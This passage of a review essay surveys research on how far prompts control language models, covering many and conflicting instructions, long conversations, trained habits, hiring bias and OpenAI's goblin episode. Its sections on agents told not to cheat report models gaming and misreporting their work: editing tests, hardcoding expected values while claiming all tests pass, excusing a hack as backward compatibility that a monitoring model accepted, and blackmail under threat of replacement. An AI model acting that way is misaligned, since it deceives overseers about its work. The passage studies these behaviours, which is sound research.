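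Putting five solved examples in the prompt almost never helped. When words were written over a picture, the models named the rule behind the examples in 74% to 100% of their explanations, yet they chose the written word only 3% to 35% of the time.

Prompts seem to fail for colour and phase because the information never reaches the language model in a usable form. Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the objects from the models' internal states. The classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate for the features that prompts controlled well, but reached at most 62% for amplitude and phase and 49% for colour.

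To get around this, the researchers trained 32 vectors, similar to a soft prompt, and inserted them where the model processes the image. In both models they tested, the vectors raised success on foreground and background from at most 68% to at least 97%. The vectors also helped with the green channel, but did little for red and blue and failed on amplitude.

Larger Qwen3.5 models were easier to steer by prompt on average, as was the larger Gemma model in AxBench. But more capable models don't always respond more to added text. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adding safety instructions to the system prompt changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro by at most 0.4 points, while the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 5.5. They suggest that strong models have already absorbed such rules and that repeating them can add noise. The strong models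 still had failures to fix, since Opus 4.5 scored 5.3 points higher with automatic checks on each tool call than with the added instructions.

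## Compliance with many, conflicting or distant instructions

A model that reliably follows an instruction given alone may break it when the prompt contains fifty others, when the user asks for the opposite, or when the instruction is forty messages back. Tests published in 2025 found that all three failures were common. Newer models handle long lists of simple instructions and direct contradictions much better, but they still have trouble in long conversations.

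### Many instructions at once

Suppose a model follows each of 20 rules in 98% of its answers, and breaking one rule has no effect on whether it follows the others. It then follows all 20 in 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67% of answers. With 50 rules, that falls to 36%. To follow all 20 rules in 95% of answers, the model would have to follow each rule 99.7% of the time.

Some instructions are harder to follow than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed various instructions given one at a time. The model always included a title or avoided commas when told to, but it got the number of paragraphs right 87% of the time, the character count 81% and the number of sentences 73%. If these errors were independent, it would meet all three counting rules in about half of its answers.

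Adding rules also makes each one harder to follow, which the calculation leaves out. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) measured this with IFScale, a benchmark in which a model must write a business report that includes every word on a list. Each word is a separate instruction. The lists ran from 10 to 500 words, and software searched the report for each word. The researchers tested 20 models from seven providers, five times at each length. GPT-4o included 94% of the words on a 10-word list, 49% with 100 words and 15% with 500. The best model at 500 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 69%.

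Performance fell in different ways as the word lists grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which write out reasoning before they answer, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply from the start and levelled off at around 7% to 15%. Because of the reasoning, o3 took about 220 seconds on a 250-word list, compared with 26 seconds on a 10-word one.

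Jaroslawicz and colleagues also compared errors in the last third of each list with errors in the first third. Position made little difference on short lists. The bias against later instructions was strongest at around 150 to 200 words, and it could be large in individual models. On a 100-word list, GPT-4.1 mini missed words in the last third 3.4 times as often as words in the first third. Beyond 300 words, models missed words throughout the list. Putting the most important instructions first is therefore most useful for prompts of moderate length.

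Most of the errors were complete omissions rather than altered forms, such as "accountable" for "accountability". When given 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout left out 35 for every one it altered. Most models' reports stayed coherent, so a reader wouldn't easily notice that anything was missing.

Models have since become much better at this task. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes rerunning IFScale in about May 2026. (Arize sells tools for testing AI systems, but it released its code and data.) Three of the original models performed much as before, while newer ones included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of a 5,000-word list, and GPT-5.5 included about 99%. On even longer lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes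 used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

A model that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still omits 50. Including a word is also an unusually easy instruction to follow, because one sentence is enough to satisfy it. Arize treats the result as evidence that long prompts are workable, not as proof that models follow every kind of instruction in them.

Conditional rules are harder to follow. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the system prompt of a real text adventure game and added up to 20 rules, each requiring the model to include certain text under a certain condition. None of the user messages conflicted with the rules, yet the pass rates of all five models approached zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts that the researchers collected contained an average of 5.1 rules that a grader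 could mark as passed or failed.

Kutomanov (2026) tried in *Instruction Capacity* to express the limit on how many instructions a model can follow as a single number. Kutomanov gave the model rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text, so the rules were independent and about equally difficult. Over 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct. The limit fell to 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, but the same method could be used to measure current ones.

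According to *AGENTIF* (2025), instructions from real agent applications averaged 1,723 words and about 11.9 constraints. Kutomanov's review of earlier research reports that the best model completely followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. By 80 rules, according to Kutomanov, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or placement. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that follows each of 80 independent rules 95% of the time follows all of them in only 1.7% of answers.

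### System instructions against user instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes training models to prioritize system messages over user messages, using example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The ranking also covers text that tools return. An example in this kind of training might contain a system message that requires English, a user request for French and an answer in English.

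Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested how well models prioritize system messages over user messages when the two harmlessly contradict each other. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of rules and tested each combination twice, swapping which rule was the system's, for 1,200 tests in total. The six models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the user asked for the opposite, they followed the system's rule in only 10% to 46% of answers on average.

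The researchers then tried better wording. In one version, the system message added "You must always follow this constraint". In another, the user's message contained both rules, labeled "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2", and the system message told the model to follow the first if they conflicted. The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied only the higher-ranked rule.

| Model | Plain system message | With emphasis | With labels and explicit ranking |
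|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 10.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2 | 31.7 | 75.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3 | 32.6 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7 | 49.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 63.8 | 71.4 |

The larger models could evidently rank two rules when the text made the ranking obvious, but the difference between a system message and a user message was a much weaker signal. Labels are hard to use in practice, though, because a developer doesn't know what a user will ask for.

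The models' existing tendencies also interfered. When neither rule had priority, all six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, and to write at least ten sentences rather than fewer than five. Such tendencies often prevailed whichever side had asked for the opposite. Others varied by model. When asked for both under 50 words and at least 300, Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the short answer and Llama-3.1-8B the long one. The models rarely pointed out the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 12% of answers, and in those it almost never followed the user's rule. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's hierarchy training.

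Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 3,000 examples of conflicts, covering four of the six types, produced uneven gains on the other two. In this small experiment, fine-tuning was not clearly better than good labels.

Mu and colleagues got larger gains from fine-tuning by using a larger, more realistic dataset. They collected 1,850 system prompts for real assistants and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each, half of which conflicted with the prompt. GPT-4o wrote the example answers. For preference tuning, the researchers paired many of these answers with worse ones from a small Mistral model and added pairs from other collections. The next table gives pass rates in percent. Its results columns cover, in order, rules from real system prompts, prompts padded with unrelated tasks, and precise requirements such as length.

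| Model | Real rules | Unrelated tasks | Precise requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9 | 21.2 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, better example answers | 46.0 | 24.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, better examples and preference tuning | 64.9 | 66.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 78.1 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 93.8 |

The wording of the test prompts stayed the same, so these gains came from changes to the weights. Most came from preference tuning, which brought a model with 8 billion weights, trained on GPT-4o's answers, roughly level with GPT-4o. GPT-4o also graded the first two tests, which could have favoured a model trained to imitate it, although its verdicts matched the researchers' in 94% of a sample. On a test that included deliberate attempts to break the rules, preference tuning left the score at about 73%.

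Mu and colleagues also tried amplifying the system prompt's effect while the model ran, much as Dong and colleagues later did. This improved the standard Llama 3.1 8B on every benchmark but barely improved their preference-tuned version, perhaps because training had already strengthened the prompt's effect.

The best models now handle direct conflicts far better. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which tests conflicts between instructions of different rank, GPT-5.4 scored between 82.6% and 99.8% at a low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 91.3% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored 100% on every test in another set from the same benchmark. *Control Illusion* used different tests, so these scores don't show exactly how much models have improved. Even a small failure rate matters in a popular product, since 1% of a million conflicts is 10,000 failures.

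### Instructions in long conversations

The system prompt stays in the model's input throughout a long conversation, but a growing amount of other text, including the assistant's own earlier answers, also influences the model's responses.

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) simulated users who change the subject, return to earlier topics, and add, alter or withdraw requirements. Each of the 150 conversations continued until the model had failed three turns in a row. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every requirement in 14.1 of them, while Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.9 and met every requirement in 3.9. Models also recovered poorly from mistakes. After a failed turn, GPT-5 got the next one right only 29% of the time.

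Jia and colleagues' main score, robustness, is the share of turns in which the model met every requirement, averaged over conversations. GPT-5 scored 66.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 60.8% and the other eight models between 39% and 55%. These scores understate how well the models did, because every conversation has to end with three failures. A model that made no other mistakes in a 19-turn conversation would score 84%.

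The requirements changed and accumulated during these conversations, so the test doesn't measure the effect of distance alone. SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark in Kutomanov's review, comes closer by testing whether models keep following requirements over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single requirement and by more than 38% with several at once. Distance seems to reduce accuracy much more when the model has several requirements to follow.

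A system prompt can help a model keep following instructions for longer in a conversation. Jia and colleagues normally gave the models a system prompt that explained the task, and they removed it for a comparison on 50 of the conversations.

| Model | Robustness with system prompt | Robustness without | Turns with system prompt | Turns without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% | 15.6 | 11.0 |
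| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.7% | 37.5% | 7.2 | 7.7 |

With only 50 conversations, the differences for DeepSeek and Llama could easily be due to chance. For Gemini, by far the strongest of the three, a general explanation at the start added more than four turns.

Repeating instructions can help too. Kutomanov describes a 2024 benchmark in which models answered questions about images over 20 turns while the user added lasting requirements. The share of requirements that the models met fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised that share by an average of 22 points, so much of the difficulty was in finding the requirements rather than obeying them. A developer's software can add such a reminder automatically. Reasoning may also help models find the relevant instructions. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the reasoning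 model o3-mini had its largest lead over GPT-4o on prompts padded with unrelated tasks, where the model has to pick out the relevant rule.

### Prohibitions

Over a long conversation, a model may stop obeying prohibitions while still meeting requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* compares the two kinds of rule in 4,416 trials on 12 models. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 and only 33% at turn 16, but it met the requirements every time. The proposed explanation is that obeying a requirement leaves visible evidence of the rule in the conversation. If the model has to end every answer with a reference number, each answer becomes an example for the next. When it obeys a ban on discussing prices, its answers contain no sign of the ban. Padding of the same length did not reproduce the decline, which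 depended mostly on the content of the added text.

In other tests, prohibitions were among the easiest instructions to follow. In Jia and colleagues' test conversations, models avoided forbidden words 89% of the time, their highest average among the 12 groups of requirements. When told to use a word an exact number of times, they did so in only 36% of cases. Kutomanov's review includes a 2026 study in which models had to follow formatting rules while working on a second task. The second task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions, but compliance with rules about the end of the answer fell by up to 50%.

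These results may differ because some prohibitions are very easy to follow. A model writing about gardening would probably not use the word "submarine" even without a ban. Banning something that training has made likely tests whether the model follows the instruction, and an agent may face this kind of ban whenever the forbidden action would help with its task.

A prohibition also has to name what it forbids, as in OpenAI's ban on goblins, and naming something can make a model more likely to mention it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. The researchers put facts about a user into the system prompt, as chatbots with long-term memory do, then asked questions to which some of those facts were irrelevant. Across 18 models, the facts inappropriately influenced the answers in a median of 53% of test cases. The researchers had selected cases that caused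 trouble for other models, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

None of those prompts told the model to keep quiet about the facts, whereas an explicit ban discourages the model from mentioning them. A direct test would compare how often a model uses a word when the prompt bans it and when the prompt never mentions it. Mu and colleagues came closer when they added lists of banned words to real system prompts, which made their tests significantly harder. But the lists both gave the model another rule to follow and put the forbidden words in its prompt, and either could have caused the extra failures.

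Developers can often avoid the problem by asking for the behaviour they want. "Write in full paragraphs" rules out bullet points without mentioning them, and every answer that complies gives the model another example to follow.

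## Trained behaviour that persists when the prompt forbids it

Bans in a prompt matter most when training has made the forbidden behaviour likely. Developers often don't know which behaviours those are, because training data can teach habits nobody intended.

### Habits nobody meant to teach

Developers assemble post-training data from many separate datasets, each meant to teach something such as coding, mathematics or refusing dangerous requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also pick up accidental patterns from these datasets. If the prompts in a coding dataset happen to use formal vocabulary, for instance, a model may learn to answer formally worded prompts with code.

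The simplest example comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. When a user asks "Is 5+8=13?", it replies "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Haiku rejects most sums of two small numbers like this. When the researchers asked about 2+5=7 in dozens of wordings, 20 times each, Haiku always denied the sum if the question was "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never if it was "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Adding "Answer only yes or no" to the basic question only lowered the rate of denial from 100% to 95%. Haiku can plainly do the addition, since its correction repeats the same sum, but something in the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user.

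The researchers built a search tool called SURF to find such habits. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in words, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes roughly 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as being in Russian or being about cars. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the behaviour. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and uses their features more often in the next round. It runs for up to 20 rounds.

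The search found failures in every model tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. In one case, a user wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle. For each model and behaviour, the researchers judged the final 75 prompts from the search. Haiku wrongly contradicted the user on 52% of one set and refused a harmless request on 100% of another. These rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because SURF looks for the prompts most likely to cause a failure. But when the researchers reworded the top prompts 20 times each, the average failure rate was usually still in the tens of percent.

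A second tool, TURF, starts from a bad answer, finds the training answers that most resemble it, and counts the features their prompts share. This requires the training data, so the researchers used TURF on Tülu 3, whose data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code when a prompt contains words like "elucidate". The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

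Tülu 3 also tends to end mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct". The training data contains more than 100,000 examples of this pattern, and when a question had two numbered parts, the phrase followed 93% of the time. Models trained on the same data without the phrase never used it, so the behaviour didn't come from pretraining. Mixing in more examples without the phrase made the model use it less often.

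That habit is harmless, but others make answers wrong. Tülu 3 learned from about 250 training examples to reject questions with false premises, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. But it also began rejecting questions with true premises, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Adding examples about real inventions reduced these denials, and the retrained models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Another dataset led Tülu 3 to give very short answers to questions in a particular layout. When researchers put logic problems into that layout, its answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a model from another family barely changed.

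Later training didn't reliably remove such habits. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others. Both the small version of Tülu 3 and the 405-billion-parameter version had them.

### What a system prompt does to these habits

Murray and colleagues repeated their search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, but didn't disappear. The prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, which may explain the improvement.

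A separate test on Tülu 3 suggests that the wording may not explain all of the improvement. The test placed different sample exchanges before the questions about real inventions. Examples of correct answers reduced the false denials, but so did random exchanges unrelated to inventions. Even ten of the training examples that reject false claims lowered the rate compared with no added text. If the examples only showed the model what kind of answer to give, these ten should have made the denials more common.

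According to the researchers, Tülu 3 learned the habit from short questions with nothing before them, so any preceding text makes a prompt look less like the training examples. Claude's system prompts are thousands of words long and could help in the same way. Comparing a system prompt with unrelated text of the same length would show how much the instructions themselves contribute.

A developer who tests a model by asking it questions without a system prompt may find habits that rarely appear in the finished product. Deleting most of a long system prompt may bring some of those habits back.

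### Agents told not to cheat

Reinforcement learning can create more worrying habits, because it strengthens whatever earns a reward. A coding model is usually rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, and it may learn to pass them in ways its developers didn't intend, which is called reward hacking. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that models such as OpenAI's o3 were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways, including fooling the scoring software by tampering with the function that measures time.

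*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating on 103 short programming problems and 349 repairs to real software projects. The tests were altered to contradict the written specification, so any program that passes them violates it. In one problem, the correct answer to a test case is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The eight models in the study could read and edit the tests, and could submit again after seeing which tests had failed.

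On the short problems, the researchers compared four versions of the instructions, all of which banned changes to the tests in capital letters. The loosest told the model to implement the function according to the specification "and pass all tests", although it was impossible to do both. The strictest told it to stop if a test was inconsistent with the specification, explain why, and not shape the code to pass. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest wording to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On unaltered problems, scores did not differ significantly between the four versions.

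Strict wording helped much less on the software repairs. GPT-5 cheated on 66% of them with loose instructions and 54% with strict ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 55% and 50%. More than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder involved changing the tests, which the instructions forbade. The OpenAI models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so that it could match two different expected values.

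Changing the software around the model often reduced cheating more than changing the wording of the prompt. Giving models a command to flag a faulty task for a human and end the session cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the repair tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still cheat in other ways. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also lowered scores on tasks that were not faulty.

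### The same test on 2026 models

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models in September and October 2026. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as checking for palindromes, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. The instructions told the model to implement the specification, forbade it to modify the test file, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts. Some prompts also mentioned repeated failures, a threat of shutdown or a human auditor.

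| Model | Attempts with cheating | Attempts that edited the test file | Cheating attempts clearly explained to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | none to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 18 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 0 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The ban on editing the test file mostly worked, since models broke it in only 27 of 840 attempts. They usually passed the bad test by changing their own program, which the ban didn't cover. In a search task, Gemini added a line that returned the expected value for the exact input in the bad test, kept a correct method for all other inputs and reported that all tests had passed.

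Two judge models reviewed the available reasoning from all 467 cheating attempts and agreed that it identified the contradiction in 97% of them. In 34% of the attempts, the model described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions. It told the model to follow the specification over any test that contradicted it, leave that test failing, and explain the conflict in its report. It was followed by a statement that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. With this wording, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 attempts. When the earlier prompt did not mention an auditor, GPT-5.6 had cheated in 97% of its attempts and Gemini in all of them.

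The researchers added this test after their main experiment, so they label it exploratory. Each model made only 40 attempts with the new sentence, and a model that cheats 7% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of never cheating in that many attempts. But the change is far too large to be due to chance.

Much of the original cheating therefore seems to have come from the prompt's wording. The prompt required code that followed the specification but also made acceptance depend on passing every test, and it didn't specify which mattered more. Given this conflict, the two Claude models never cheated and reported the bad test in 238 of 240 attempts, while Gemini always cheated. All seven models received the same instructions, so their training determined how each one handled the ambiguity. The added sentence resolved the ambiguity, so the outcome no longer depended on each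 model's training.

Mentioning an auditor reduced cheating less reliably. Kimi's cheating fell from 57 of 60 attempts to 26, and GPT-5.6's from 97% to 75%, but DeepSeek's, Qwen's and Gemini's fell little or not at all. Telling GPT-5.6, DeepSeek and Qwen that they had already failed several times raised their combined cheating rate from 68% to 86%. Threatening shutdown made no difference, although Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reported that models facing replacement in a simulated workplace took harmful actions such as blackmail.

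GPT-5.6's answers about what it would do did not predict its behaviour in the coding tasks. Before those tasks, it answered 200 questions about workplace dilemmas, each with an honest option and a shortcut, and never chose the shortcut. Developers have to observe a model doing the task to know whether an instruction works.

### Bans outside coding and during training

A developer can also ban the exact trick they want to prevent. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested such bans in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. In one, a sales agent has reached the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer service agent can avoid bad ratings by not showing the feedback link to angry customers.

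Forbidding the specific trick reduced cheating in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely cheated to begin with. In the sales setting, the cheating rate dropped almost to zero, but on programming problems with one wrong test it changed much less. The researchers point out that developers of real products wouldn't know every possible trick in advance, so a ban would probably help them less than it did in the tests.

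They also compared four pairs of open models before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Cheating increased in all four pairs, by between 32% (in Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight Think model) and 170%. On average, it rose 43% in the settings without coding and 301% in the coding ones. The programming bans may have been weak because reinforcement learning had strengthened cheating most in coding. Sales and programming tasks differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

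In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four small open models on difficult programming problems. A program could trick the test software into reporting a pass. During training, the system prompt described three such tricks, with a request to use them in some runs and a prohibition in others. The prohibition delayed the cheating and made it less common, but didn't prevent it.

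This probably happens because the ban stays the same throughout training while rewards accumulate. Once a model breaks the ban and passes, training makes it more likely to do so again. One trained model could still identify the tricks as cheating, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

### Fairness instructions in hiring

A program written to satisfy a faulty test contains evidence of the cheating. Discrimination in hiring is harder to detect because each decision can look reasonable, and the bias appears only when someone compares many decisions.

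Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés for IT jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. They submitted every résumé more than once, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a different race or gender. They tried four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal, and the longest spent several paragraphs on fair hiring. Two of the four also ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups.

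These instructions appeared to work in a simple version of the test, where the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then kept the instructions and added Meta's name, the job locations and text from the company's careers page. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from under 2 points to 11. The gap rose to between 6 and 9 points in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when the models answered only yes or no.

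Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's text included passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which could have explained the bias, but it was about as large after the researchers removed those passages.

Asking the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding eliminated the measurable bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. It described the same career as worth an interview under one name and as too focused on government and military work under another.

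Activation steering worked much better than the instructions. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in the open models' internal states that corresponded to race and gender, and moved each state to a neutral midpoint along them. The remaining bias was usually under 1 point and never above 2.5. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The models therefore contained the information behind the bias, and it could be neutralised, but telling them to ignore it had not been enough.

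The simple test may have made the instructions look more effective than they were. The open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates in that test, so acceptance rates could not differ much between groups. With the company details added, Mistral accepted only 40%, which left many more decisions close enough for a name to change the outcome. The bias also returned under the top-10% rule, which fits this explanation. But Karvonen and Marks didn't test the explanation separately, and earlier studies had found that similar instructions reduced measurable bias in simple settings.

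### Why some instructions worked

The clearest successes came from prompts that told the model what to do when two demands conflicted. A ban on editing tests left the model free to cheat in any other way. The sentence Ozer and Nti added ruled out those other ways too and gave the model an honest way to finish. Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt did much the same on short problems. Neither experiment tested the rule separately from the alternative it offered, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

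Clear wording was not enough to stop GPT-5 from cheating on the software repairs. A stronger habit of cheating doesn't seem to be the reason, because with loose instructions the model cheated less often on the repairs (66%) than on the short problems (92%). In the Bayesian account, an instruction that supplied a fixed amount of evidence would lower the log odds of cheating by the same amount in both settings. The actual drop was about 7.0 on the short problems but 0.5 on the repairs, where a drop of 7.0 would have reduced cheating from 66% to about 0.2%. The wording was slightly different for the repairs, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Something about the more realistic task made the instruction less effective.

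The models may have failed to notice the contradiction among many files, or found a plausible excuse for it. In one repair, Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop using an outdated setting. Instead, it made its program prefer that setting, as the altered test required, and called this backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, an earlier model that was checking for cheating, accepted the excuse.

Failure to notice the faults can't explain most of GPT-5's cheating, because its cheating rate fell to 9% on the same repairs when it had a command for flagging faulty tasks. Without that command, the strict prompt instructed GPT-5 to stop, but the software kept reporting failed tests and waiting for another attempt. This conflict is probably only part of the explanation, because the short problems also came with repeated feedback, though over fewer turns.

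The strength of a model's trained tendency to cheat is better measured by how often it cheats despite a clear rule and an acceptable alternative than by how often it cheats under a vague prompt. GPT-5.6 went from cheating almost always to not at all after one sentence was added to the prompt, so its original rate mostly reflected how it interpreted an unclear request. Claude Opus 4.1 is the strongest case of a training failure here. It cheated on about half of the repairs, mainly by editing tests that the prompt told it in capitals to leave alone, and giving it the option to stop changed this relatively little. The newer Claude models did not cheat, which suggests that training can remove the tendency, although Ozer and Nti's tasks were much simpler than real repairs.

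The hiring instructions seem to have failed for a different reason. Although they were clear and nothing in the experiment rewarded the models for favouring anyone, a model that sees one résumé at a time can't compare its decision with the one it would have made under another name. It therefore has no direct way to check whether it is complying, however emphatic the instructions are. Deleting names would only partly help, because the models also showed bias when an otherwise anonymous résumé listed membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college.

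## Deployed products corrected by prompt

Several companies have corrected unwanted behavior in a released product by changing the prompt first and training the model later, because a prompt is quicker to change than a model's weights. In a few cases, the companies or outsiders have published enough detail to show what happened.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more common still, particularly in conversations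 with users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities.

Nerdy's system prompt described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78).

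The prompt explained some of the quirkiness, but OpenAI traced the mentions of goblins to a reward signal it had used in reinforcement learning to teach the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets staff audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problems. The reward was a proxy for playfulness, and mentioning a goblin was an easy way to raise it, which is a case of Goodhart's law.

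OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. For a rare word, multiplying both rates by the same factor adds about the same amount to the log odds in both conditions. In the Bayesian account, that looks like a change in the model's prior rather than in its response to one prompt.

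OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a goblin. The model then mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word even more likely, including in conversations where the reward never applied. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Tülu 3 picked up its stock phrases from training data in much the same way.

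OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. Willison recorded the instruction, which was to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. It appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

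OpenAI's post doesn't report how well the instruction worked, but it includes a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, so any user could compare the two versions.

After the company removed the Nerdy prompt, it measured a drop in mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's traffic, as expected if about two-thirds of them came from that personality. But GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Removing the prompt eliminated the extra goblin mentions that depended on it, but the tendency remained in the weights.

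### When a trained habit spreads to other prompts

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit trained under one system prompt spreads to others, using mentions of goblins as the habit. They had a model answer thousands of ordinary questions and mention goblins in its answers. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on these answers, with the same system prompt before every example, and counted mentions of goblins under other prompts.

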